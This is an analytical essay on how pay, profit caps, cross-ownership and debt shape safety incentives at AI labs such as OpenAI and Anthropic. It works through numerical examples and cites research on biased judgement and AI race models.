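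A harder problem is that evaluators paid in cash would miss out on gains in the company's stock. Someone who took cash at Anthropic a few years ago would have watched colleagues become extremely rich, and many good candidates would refuse such a job or leave it for one with stock. The company would also have to decide who counts as an evaluator. The people who approve a release include senior managers, and a researcher who moves between building models and testing them would have to change pay schemes each time. Switching to cash now also wouldn't affect the stock that evaluators already own, most of which is still under lock-up at Anthropic.

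Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied with the best objection he knew of to paying evaluators in cash, though he still favored doing so. If evaluators have as much stock as everyone else, a warning that could shut the company down costs them a lot of money, so other people have more reason to believe it. Evaluators with the same pay as their colleagues may also seem like part of the team, which could make the rest of the company more willing to accept a costly decision.

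To test the first part of this objection, suppose an evaluator examines 100 models, 20 of them dangerous. The evidence of danger is strong for eight of the 20, and equally ambiguous for the other 12 and for 12 safe models. An evaluator paid in cash warns about all 32, while one paid in stock warns only about the eight clear cases, because they won't give up $500,000 to warn about an ambiguous one.

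| | Evaluator paid in cash | Evaluator paid in stock |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 32 | 8 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 62.5% | 100% |
| Dangerous models with no warning | 0 | 12 |

The stockholder's warnings are more credible, as Greenblatt's objection predicts. If managers act only on warnings that are at least 80% likely to be right, they ignore the evaluator paid in cash and release all 20 dangerous models, whereas they heed the stockholder and stop eight. If they act on any warning that is more likely right than wrong, the evaluator paid in cash stops all 20 but also causes 12 needless delays.

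But an evaluator paid in cash can also say which warnings rest on strong evidence. Managers who trust the evaluator can then stop the same eight models and look more closely at the other 24. Paying in stock is better only if managers think the evaluator exaggerates, perhaps because they see safety staff as people who object to everything. Managers at some companies do think this, so the objection has some force. Their suspicion still seems a poor reason to give the evaluator a financial motive to stay quiet about ambiguous cases, where the evaluator's judgement matters most.

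The signal also depends on managers knowing how much stock the evaluator owns, whether they have hedged it and how much they care about money. Greenblatt acknowledged that a warning may be a weaker signal if it comes from someone who clearly doesn't care about money. When an evaluator expects a ruinous accident, a warning protects their stock. The warning is still believable then, but only because the evaluator has a financial stake in being right.

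Another participant in the discussion answered that a company should estimate the risk objectively and then take actions it chose in advance, regardless of how loyal the evaluator seems or how much they lost by speaking. Greenblatt agreed but did not expect AI companies to work that well. The disagreement is mostly about how managers behave when they receive a warning. Paying evaluators in cash is better if the main problem is that they stay silent, but stock might help if the main problem is that managers ignore them.

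The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accepted Anthropic stock despite strong concerns about AI. He left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 to help shape the character of its Claude models. In his essay about the move, he gave the kind of technology that companies like Anthropic are building a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He has also written publicly about accepting the stock, a decision that drew criticism. His openness lets readers take the stake into account when he writes about Anthropic, but it doesn't change what he would lose from a delay. A critic can object to the stake without doubting his sincerity.

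### Experiments on biased judgement

In the effort model, the evaluator sees the danger correctly and then decides whether to act. Psychologists have found that a stake in the outcome can also affect what people see, even when they try to be fair and are paid to be accurate.

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports an experiment in which people played auditors. They all read the same information about a fictional company for sale, but some acted for the buyer and others for the seller. The researchers asked them for their private opinion of the company's true value and promised a reward for coming close to the estimate of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave values about 30% higher on average than the buyers' auditors, according to *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002).

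Since the private estimates were as biased as the public ones, Moore and colleagues concluded that the auditors believed their own figures. An employer could not correct such a bias by asking its evaluators to be honest, because they would already think they were being honest.

The 2002 article also reports a test in which 139 auditors from a large accounting firm judged several ambiguous sets of accounts. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the company's accounts followed the rules, so training and experience apparently did not remove the bias.

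These results support the case against stock, but they also suggest that paying evaluators only in cash would solve just part of the problem. The professional auditors had no money at stake in the accounts, and an imagined client still swayed them. An evaluator paid only in cash still has an employer, a manager and friends at work who want to release the product.

Telling people about a conflict of interest may not help either. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers look closely at a jar of coins and suggest its value to someone who had seen it only briefly. When advisers earned more if that person guessed accurately, they suggested about $16 on average. When they earned more if the person guessed high, they suggested about $20, or about $24 if they also had to reveal how they were paid. Listeners who knew this trusted the advice less, but not by enough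 to offset the higher suggestions. The advisers may have felt that the warning made exaggeration fair, or they may have expected listeners to discount what they said.

These experiments used small payments and problems that took minutes. An evaluator at a lab has weeks to study a model, colleagues who check the work and a much stronger reason to avoid a mistake. The evaluator may also have millions of dollars at stake. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on AI safety staff, so the size of the bias in their work is unknown.

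*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) gives some idea of when the bias arises. Pairs of participants read the testimony from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One person in each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for a guess within $5,000 of the actual award, and the pair then tried to settle the case.

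When people knew their role before they read the testimony, the motorcyclists' guesses were $18,555 higher on average than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their role only after reading it, the gap was $6,936 and 6% failed to settle. Most of the bias therefore seems to have come from how people read the evidence. Safety evaluators at AI labs usually get their first stock when they join, before they have read any test results.

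## Profit caps and limited liability

Limited liability restricts shareholders' losses but not their gains, which makes risky plans more attractive to them than to the public. In 2019 OpenAI tried to reduce that attraction by capping the returns of its investors and staff. In October 2025 it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary stock.

### How a cap changes the choice

Let V be a company's value when its owners cash out, D its debts and C a cap on what the owners may receive. The owners get

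min(max(V − D, 0), C).

Lenders collect first, and the owners receive what is left, V − D. If the debts D exceed the company's value V, the owners receive nothing and owe nothing. If the amount left exceeds the cap C, the excess goes to someone else, such as a charity.

Suppose a company with no debts and one owner can choose between two plans. The safe plan would make the company worth $1 billion for certain, while the risky plan would make it worth $5 billion or nothing, at even odds. Without a cap, the owner expects $2.5 billion from the risky plan and prefers it. If the owner's payout is capped at $1 billion, the expected payout from the risky plan falls to $500 million, so the owner prefers the safe plan.

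If the charity takes everything above a cap of 1,000, it gets nothing from the safe plan and expects 2,000 from the risky one. With the cap, the charity rather than the owner is tempted to choose the risky plan.

| Cap | Owner, safe plan | Owner, risky plan | Charity, safe plan | Charity, risky plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, or 5,000 and above | 1,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,000 |
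| 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 500 | 500 | 250 | 500 | 2,250 |

A cap of 10,000 would change nothing, because the company can never be worth that much. A cap of 3,000 would reduce the owner's profit, but the risky plan would still earn the owner more on average. The owner switches to the cautious plan only when the cap is below 2,000. That threshold depends on the odds, and if the risky plan succeeded nine times out of ten, the cap would have to be below about 1,111. Whoever sets the cap therefore needs to know roughly how much the cautious plan will earn and how likely the risky plan is to succeed, and the founders of a new company usually know neither.

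A charity that only receives money from the company can do little to act on its preference for the risky plan. But if the charity also controls the company, the cap means that the party making the decision has the largest financial interest in gambling. The charity's directors may care enough about safety to resist, but they may also think about how much good they could do with another 4,000.

### Debt

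Limited liability made no difference to the owner above, because a company without debts cannot be worth less than nothing. If the company owes 800, the safe plan leaves the owner 200, and the risky plan leaves either 4,200 or nothing, which is 2,100 on average. The risky plan is then worth more than ten times as much to the owner as the safe one, up from two and a half times without the debt.

A share in an indebted company behaves like a call option, which is an option to buy. The owner can in effect buy the company from its lenders for 800, and will do so only if it is worth more than that. The owner can therefore gain even from a gamble that lowers the company's average value. If success brought only 1,800 instead of 5,000, the risky plan would be worth 900 on average, which is less than the safe one. An owner who had to cover all the debts would expect 100 from the risky plan and 200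 from the safe one, and would choose the safe one. With limited liability, the owner expects 500 from the risky plan and chooses it. That is 300 more than the safe plan offers, but the lenders' average falls from 800 to 400, so the company's total value falls by 100 on average.

Debt can also make a cap ineffective. If the company owes 800, an owner capped at 1,000 expects 500 from the original risky plan and 200 from the cautious one. The cap would have to be below 400 for the owner to prefer caution. A cap that works for a company without debt may therefore stop working once the company borrows heavily to build data centers.

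### Harm that no owner pays for

Lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or attaching conditions to a loan, but a stranger harmed by an AI system has no chance to do either. If the risky plan's failure also does 10,000 of damage to outsiders, the plan costs everyone combined 2,500 on average, while the safe plan brings a gain of 1,000. The uncapped owner still expects to gain 2,500 from the risky plan. A law requiring the company to pay for the damage would not change this, because the company has nothing left when the plan fails.

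Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses how people and firms behave when they cannot pay for all the harm they cause. Because they can lose no more than they own, they take too little care and engage too readily in dangerous activities.

Liability can work even if the company in the example cannot pay the full 10,000. Suppose the company would also lose other assets worth A in an accident, where A is at most 10,000. The owner then expects (5,000 + A)/2 from the risky plan and 1,000 + A from the safe one, so the safe plan is better for the owner once A exceeds 3,000. The owner of a company with 1,000 in the bank would still choose the risky plan.

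Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, but Shavell showed that moral hazard can make it counterproductive. If the insurer cannot observe how much care the company takes, full cover weakens the company's incentive to be careful, because it protects assets the company would otherwise risk losing.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes a remedy for harms too large for any company or insurer to pay for. If a company causes a smaller accident that it can pay for, and the accident shows that it risked a much larger one, courts would award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. Weil also favors compulsory insurance and holding developers of advanced AI liable for some harms even if nobody can prove carelessness.

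Suppose the risky plan causes a minor accident four out of five times that it succeeds, and each accident does 50 of damage. Paying compensation would lower the owner's average payoff by only 20. But the company is worth 5,000 when the plan succeeds, so it could pay far more. If a court charged it more than 3,750 for each minor accident, the risky plan would be worth less than 1,000 to the owner, who would then choose the safe plan, even though a court could collect nothing after a disaster.

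An award of 3,750 would be 75 times the damage. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above single-digit multiples of the compensation would be constitutional, so American law would probably have to change. A court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened. And the minor accidents need to share causes with the major one, or a company could avoid the awards by preventing small accidents while the larger danger remained.

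Caps can keep such awards from changing the owner's choice. If the company owes 800 and the owner's cap is 1,000, the owner prefers the risky plan, as before. An award of 3,000 after a success would not change that, because the company would still have 1,200 left and the owner would still collect 1,000. The whole award would come out of the charity's share.

### OpenAI's original terms

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company, which would raise money from investors while the nonprofit's board remained in control (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. The company negotiated each investor's cap in advance and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Employees' returns were capped too.

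The first cap was so high that, as TechCrunch pointed out, a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap had any effect. But OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed its investors and staff. The cap was meant for that outcome, in which the nonprofit would have received most of the money.

As in the worked example, the party with a claim on the excess, here OpenAI's nonprofit, also ran the company. OpenAI allowed only a minority of the nonprofit's directors to hold a financial stake at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. These rules covered the directors' own financial interests, not the nonprofit's claim on the excess. However, the nonprofit's stated purpose was to make advanced AI safe and beneficial, and investors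 and staff agreed in writing that this came first, even if they lost their whole stake. OpenAI also said it would merge with another organization that shared its values to avoid a race, even if investors received nothing.

Less is public about the later caps. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now", apparently for new investors. The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its initial investment, while Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, mentions a rumor that it was 20 times. The lower figure fits better with Fortune's (2019) report that Microsoft was not in the first round and that later investors would have different caps.

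According to the forum post, The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that the caps would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, a 100-fold cap would become 249-fold after five years and 619-fold after ten. Rising caps leave less for the nonprofit, but they may make investors more patient. An investor who expects to reach a fixed cap wants to reach it soon, since the same sum is worth less later. If the cap grows by 20% a year, waiting a year for a safer release costs that investor little or nothing.

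### From caps to ordinary stock

In late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, which The Fletcher School says would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional business without profit caps. Weiss cites a Reuters report that the company had two years to do so. OpenAI then proposed to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would have given up control in exchange for a large block of shares.

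Former insiders, AI researchers and legal scholars urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI changed it to keep the nonprofit in control, but still intended to remove the caps. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, Altman seemed to argue that many companies would build human-level AI, so none would make the enormous profits once expected. If so, the nonprofit's claim on profits above the caps was worth less than people had thought, and the nonprofit needed less in exchange for giving it up.

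The worked example supports the first step of this argument. If competition reduced the risky plan's payoff on success from 5,000 to 1,500, a charity that took everything above 1,000 would expect 250 from it instead of 2,000. But the caps would then hardly matter to investors either, and investors had made $6.6 billion conditional on the caps' removal. Weiss makes a similar point about critics who had called the caps too high to have any effect. If investor pressure did lead to the restructuring, investors must have thought the caps might cost them money.

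Some of the earliest investors may already have been close to their limit. If the company was worth $3 billion when they invested, a hundredfold gain would put its value at $300 billion, ignoring the effect of issuing new shares. The staff stock sale of October 2025 valued OpenAI well above that.

OpenAI completed the change on October 28, 2025, after Delaware's attorney general reviewed it for more than a year and did not object (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). The California Department of Justice (2025) also agreed not to object, in return for signed commitments. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees hold the remaining 47%.

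All of them now own the same kind of stock, which rises in proportion to the company's value. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the returns as uncapped. Weiss says only that OpenAI's wording could suggest that it removed or changed the caps, and notes that some critics say the company never disclosed the details. Ordinary stock of this kind is hard to reconcile with a cap, so Transformer's reading is probably right.

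### What the present structure rewards

The change affected investors and the nonprofit in opposite ways. The table shows the worked example under the old structure, with a cap of 1,000, and under the new one, with the Foundation's 26% share.

| Holder | Safe plan | Risky plan, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Investors and staff with a cap of 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Nonprofit that takes the excess | 0 | 2,000 |
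| Investors and staff with 74% of the stock | 740 | 1,850 |
| Foundation with 26% of the stock | 260 | 650 |

Investors and staff used to prefer the safe plan and now prefer the risky one. The Foundation still prefers the risky plan, but less strongly, because it now receives something from the safe one. Taylor (2025), chair of OpenAI's board, writes in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit now has a direct path to major resources before human-level AI arrives. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, objects that the nonprofit gave up most of the company's potential profits in return. Both points hold in the example, where the Foundation gets 260 more than before if the company is cautious and expects to get 1,350 less if it gambles.

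Whether the trade was fair depends mainly on how likely enormous profits were. The change in the owners' incentives matters more for safety. Under the old structure, capped investors wanted caution while the nonprofit gained from risk. Now they all gain when the share price rises, so no large shareholder has a financial reason to be more cautious than the others.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a contract that lets it acquire more shares at a set price. If OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, the Foundation receives additional equity, and it receives more the further the price is above that level. OpenAI describes the additional equity as "significant" without giving an amount.

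For the share price to rise tenfold in 15 years, it must grow by about 16.6% a year. At 15% a year, the price would rise about eightfold and the warrant would pay nothing, while at 18% it would rise about twelvefold and the warrant would pay. Suppose the Foundation had to choose between a plan certain to multiply the price by eight and one with even odds of multiplying it by sixteen or reducing it to zero. The two plans are worth the same on average to an ordinary shareholder, but the warrant pays only if the gamble succeeds, which gives the Foundation a reason to prefer the gamble.

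The warrant's long life partly offsets this. The Foundation collects nothing on the warrant from a brief jump in the price, and an accident that ruined the company before 2040 would make it worthless. The Foundation therefore has a reason to avoid such accidents, even if investors might have sold their shares by then.

The stock gives the Foundation a more immediate interest in the share price. At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, an OpenAI lawyer told the jury that the Foundation had roughly $200 billion in assets, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. If nearly all of that is OpenAI stock, a 10% fall in the share price would cost the Foundation about $20 billion. By comparison, its first philanthropic commitment, which covers curing diseases and protecting society from AI risks, is for $25 billion.

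The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, so it could still insist on caution. Its Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practices across OpenAI. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves on the Foundation's board but has no vote on the company's. At the time of the change, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board, although OpenAI promised that a second would leave the company's board within a year. Because the boards overlap so much, the directors' independence depends more on their own judgement than on any separation between the boards, and Transformer says these directors largely defer to Altman.

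Some of OpenAI's own funding is also conditional. Amazon agreed in early 2026 to invest $50 billion, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). If a failed safety test delayed both, it would also delay the $35 billion.

OpenAI has nevertheless put off its listing. Revell's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (2026) reports that Altman said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year because it wanted to put safety and alignment first. This is some evidence that money is not OpenAI's only consideration, but the company may have had other reasons too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027 and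 had lowered its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, because investors had shown less interest than it had hoped.

### Weiss's case against caps

Weiss doubts that profit caps do much to protect the public. Caps are meant to work because investors and staff will give up some money for the public good, but only up to a point, so reducing what they can gain from an unsafe decision makes them more likely to put the public good first. In the effort model, a cap reduces H, the payoff from breaking a safety commitment, so a smaller M, the agent's own concern for the outcome, is enough to outweigh it.

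Weiss's first objection is that many investors in AI companies profit in ways that a cap does not cover. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups in 2023. Such investors often want early access to technology or customers for their own products. In a survey Weiss cites, only 11% of 79 corporate investment units put financial returns ahead of strategic aims. A cloud company with a capped stake in a lab can still earn uncapped profits from selling the lab computing power, and may therefore push for faster development.

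Individuals can have other sources of profit too. Weiss points to reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing business, with companies in which Altman had an interest, including the fusion company Helion and the website Reddit. These deals may have been fair to OpenAI, but even a fair deal gives someone with an interest in the other company a reason to want OpenAI to grow, whatever the limit on their formal stake in OpenAI.

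OpenAI's experience in November 2023 is consistent with this objection. When the board fired Altman, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within days. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, an article in the Harvard Law Review, blames "superstakeholders", essential staff and suppliers who also hold large stakes in a company's future profits. OpenAI still had its profit caps, and they did not stop those groups from overruling the board. Money may not have been the main reason, though, since many employees may simply have trusted Altman more than the directors who fired him.

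Weiss's second objection is that a cap can turn an investor against safety measures. Two shareholders, Romeo and Juliette, each own half of a company worth $100 million. The managers want to add a safety feature that has an even chance of raising the company's value to $120 million or lowering it to $90 million. Juliette, who has no cap, supports the feature because she expects her half to rise from $50 million to $52.5 million. Romeo, who has a cap of $50 million, gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5 million if it fails. He opposes it because he would lose $2.5 million on average.

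With a $5 million cap, Romeo would receive the same amount whatever happened, so even a slight concern for the public would be enough to win his support. He would have the same incentives as Juliette if the cap were $500 million. Weiss argues that caps near the expected payout change behavior the most, and may change it in the wrong direction.

The result depends on treating the safety feature as a gamble. Many safety measures are closer to insurance, with a certain cost that prevents a rare disaster. Suppose the same company has a 90% chance of being worth $120 million and a 10% chance of an accident that leaves it worth nothing. A $15 million test program would remove the danger and make the company worth $105 million for certain. Juliette's half would fall from an average of $54 million to $52.5 million, so she would oppose the program. Romeo, whose share is capped at $50 million, would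 expect $45 million without the program and $50 million with it, so he would support it.

A cap therefore makes owners favor measures that protect what they already have and oppose those that might increase it. Delaying a release until a model passes its tests seems closer to insurance, particularly for a company that is already very valuable. A long research project that might make AI safer and more profitable is closer to Weiss's example. Since the commitments discussed here are mostly promises to test and delay, his second objection seems weaker than the first.

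Weiss also worries that unusual structures make it harder to attract investors and skilled staff, who can choose companies that offer unlimited gains. Only a few very desirable startups can persuade them to accept less, and the late-2024 funding terms suggest that even OpenAI could no longer do so on the scale it needed. A cap that applied to every leading lab would avoid this problem, because investors would have no uncapped rival to choose instead.

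### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI developers commit in advance to give away a share of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinarily large compared with the output of the world economy. The share would rise with the profits. The promise would cost a company little when it was made, because hardly any company expects to earn so much, but it could be worth a great deal if one earned that much.

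The main purpose of the clause is to share the benefits of AI, and its effect on risk-taking depends on the share it takes. Suppose the owner in the worked example must give away a fraction t of everything above 1,000. The risky plan is then worth

2,500 − 2,000t

to the owner on average, and the safe plan is still worth 1,000. The owner switches to the safe plan only if t is above three-quarters. A clause that took half would raise 1,000 on average for its beneficiaries and leave the owner gambling.

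A partial share has an advantage over a cap, because the owner keeps some of every additional dollar. If Romeo had to give up only half of everything above $50 million, he would receive $55 million if Weiss's safety feature succeeded and $45 million if it failed. That averages $50 million, so he would no longer have a financial reason to oppose the feature.

A windfall clause could also direct the excess profits to people who do not control the company. OpenAI's nonprofit had a claim on the excess profits and also ran the company that would make them. Outside beneficiaries would be just as tempted by the risky plan but would have no power to choose it. They might also be harder to persuade to give up their claim. OpenAI's nonprofit agreed to exchange its claim for ordinary stock while its own board controlled the company that needed the change. A company that wanted to cancel a windfall clause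 would have to negotiate with beneficiaries it did not control, provided the contract let them enforce the clause in court.

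## Investors who gain when the company they back loses

Google competes with Anthropic and owns more than an eighth of it. Microsoft owns over a quarter of OpenAI and some of Anthropic. Investors like these may gain from a setback at one company if another picks up its customers. A lender or shareholder can also gain from a company's failure without owning a rival, by buying protection that pays out more than the failure would lose them.

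### Owning part of a rival

Suppose two labs are racing to build some valuable AI system, and the winner gets a prize V. The first lab owns a share s of the second. It receives V if it wins and sV if its rival does, so winning is worth (1 − s)V more to it than losing. If cutting a safety corner raises its chance of winning by Δ, the shortcut is worth

Δ(1 − s)V

before any costs. With s = 0.14, the temptation is 14% smaller than it would be without the stake.

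Let V be $100 billion and Δ be five percentage points. The shortcut is then worth $5 billion to a lab with no stake in its rival and $4.3 billion to a lab with a 14% stake. If the shortcut also adds $4.5 billion to the lab's expected accident costs, only the lab without the stake takes it. But the stake discourages honest effort just as much. A lab that could gain the same five points by spending $4.5 billion on better research would do so only if it had no stake. Some of the lost research might have made the model safer.

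The stake also does less to prevent the shortcut if the accident would benefit the rival. If the lab's whole loss became its rival's gain, the lab would get 14% of it back through its shares. The average cost of the accident would fall to $3.87 billion, below $4.3 billion, so the lab would take the shortcut after all. A stake in a rival therefore encourages caution mainly about accidents that would hurt both companies.

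### How much each team minds losing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level z between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability z and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI wins and works, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 after a disaster.

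Armstrong and colleagues use e for a team's "enmity" towards its rivals. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. For a lab that cares only about money and owns a share s of its rival, e equals 1 − s, because the rival's victory is worth s times as much to the lab as its own. A 14% stake therefore lowers e from 1 to 0.86.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth ez more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team already wins one race in n, and it is now more likely to cause a disaster when it does, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance at

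z = μ/(en),

or at total safety if that figure is above 1.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two labs that own equal shares of each other, with μ = 1. At that value, dropping every precaution helps a lab in the race as much as the largest possible lead in capability would.

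| Share each lab owns of the other | Risk of disaster if neither lab knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 14% | 42% | 64% | 61% |
| 50% | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model, but stakes of 14% don't reduce it by much. They help even less when more labs compete. With five labs that each own 14% of each of the others, the risk in the version without information falls only from 80% to 77%.

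Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology or merging projects to lower enmity, which is how much each team minds another team winning. Labs could also lower it by owning shares in each other. But the model assigns capability at random, so it leaves out the honest effort to improve capability that such stakes would discourage. It also gives every team the same enmity, while the largest real stakes are one-way. Google's shares in Anthropic reduce what Google gains by beating Anthropic, but they don't make Anthropic's other shareholders mind less if Google wins.

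### The stakes in late 2026

When Anthropic listed in November, Amazon owned 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to the final prospectus figures in Lichtenberg (2026), *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Amazon would own 23.6% if it exchanged all the convertible notes it holds for shares. Google and Amazon also sell their own models, Gemini and Nova, which compete with Anthropic's Claude.

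Google's stake includes about $10 billion of stock bought at the listing price, part of a $26 billion sale to seven suppliers. Nvidia also agreed to buy $10 billion, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and Microsoft was among the other buyers. Nvidia's purchase is about 0.9% of Anthropic and Microsoft's was probably less than 0.5%, although both companies had agreed to invest in Anthropic before.

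Several of the same companies own part of OpenAI. Microsoft has about 27%. Nvidia agreed in February to invest $30 billion, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). That would be about 3.5% of OpenAI at its later valuation of $852 billion. Amazon has roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. By the end of July, Amazon had paid its full $50 billion investment, including the part that was originally conditional.

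In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI* (2026), M.G. Siegler calls such stakes "clear hedges" on the technology companies' own AI work. This is fair in Google's case, because if Gemini loses customers to Claude, Google's Anthropic shares offset a little of the loss.

An investor with stakes in two labs gains from a setback at one if the other picks up enough of the lost value. Amazon would gain from a setback at Anthropic only if OpenAI gained nearly three times what Anthropic lost. Microsoft could gain from a much smaller shift. Suppose it owns 3% of Anthropic, which is probably too high. If a safety delay cost Anthropic $10 billion in value and half of that moved to OpenAI, Microsoft would lose $300 million on its Anthropic stake and gain $1.35 billion on its OpenAI stake. It would also lose some fees from selling Claude through its cloud service, but it would probably still gain overall.

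Microsoft has a financial reason to welcome caution at Anthropic and resist it at OpenAI. Amazon more likely has the opposite incentive. Nvidia sells chips to much of the industry, so it probably cares less about which lab wins than about how much they all spend. It might lose little from a delay at one lab but could lose a great deal if every lab promised to slow down.

### Influence without votes

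Investors in a typical startup get seats on the board and can veto some major decisions, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. The technology companies have much less formal power over the leading labs. Amazon and Google hold a class of Anthropic stock that carries no votes, and the suppliers bought the same class. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), these shares generally become voting stock only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. At OpenAI, Microsoft has the slightly larger stake, but the OpenAI Foundation appoints the board, as Pritchard (2026) notes in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*

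Contracts also give these investors influence. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. The two commitments together average about $28 billion a year. Dina reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. A long safety delay would reduce that revenue but not what Anthropic owes, so its managers have a reason to avoid one even if no investor complains.

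Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft also brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that its cloud providers may put other customers' computing needs first, "including competitors in which they have invested". A provider that did this could hold back a lab without using any shareholder voting rights. There is no public evidence that any of the three has done this to Anthropic, and one that did would damage its own investment.

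Google also has some direct financial leverage over Anthropic. It had agreed to provide further funding on certain conditions, and *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google could tie the money to revenue targets. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that about $10 billion of that funding remained available after the listing. A revenue target makes delaying a release more expensive, because a lab that misses the target may lose the funding as well as the sales.

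An investor without votes can also influence a lab by offering jobs to its staff. Fan and Nguyen recount that in the OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023, nearly 670 of 700 employees signed a letter that threatened to leave and cited Microsoft's assurance of jobs. The assurance made their threat credible and did not depend on how many shares Microsoft owned.

### Empty creditors

A lender normally loses money when a borrower fails. It can protect itself with a credit default swap, a contract in which it pays a regular fee and receives compensation if the borrower defaults. The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black used the term "empty creditor" for a lender that has shed most or all of its risk through such contracts but kept its legal rights, such as the right to vote on a plan to rescue the borrower. A lender whose protection exceeds its loan can profit if the borrower fails.

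Suppose a company owes a lender $100 million and cannot pay in full. If the lender agrees to reduce the debt, it will receive $80 million. If it refuses, the company will go bankrupt and the lender will recover only $50 million. The lender also holds swaps that cover a fraction h of the loan. They pay h × $50 million after a bankruptcy and nothing after a voluntary deal. The lender does better to refuse the deal when

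50 + 50h > 80,

which means when h is above 0.6. A lender can therefore prefer bankruptcy with only 60% of its loan covered. Once h is above 1, it would rather see the company go bankrupt than be repaid in full.

Patrick Bolton and Martin Oehmke showed in *Credit Default Swaps and the Empty Creditor Problem* (2011) that protecting lenders against default also has a benefit. A borrower that could repay is less likely to try to bargain its debt down if the lender doesn't fear the borrower's bankruptcy, so lenders are willing to lend more. But in Bolton and Oehmke's model, lenders buy more protection than is best for lender and borrower together, and some companies go bankrupt when a deal would have saved them.

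The same argument could apply to a loan with safety conditions. If a lab broke its promise to test a model before release, a lender with no protection might overlook the breach, because enforcing the terms could ruin the lab and cost the lender its money. A protected lender would find it easier to enforce the terms, and would also have less reason to care whether the lab had a good excuse.

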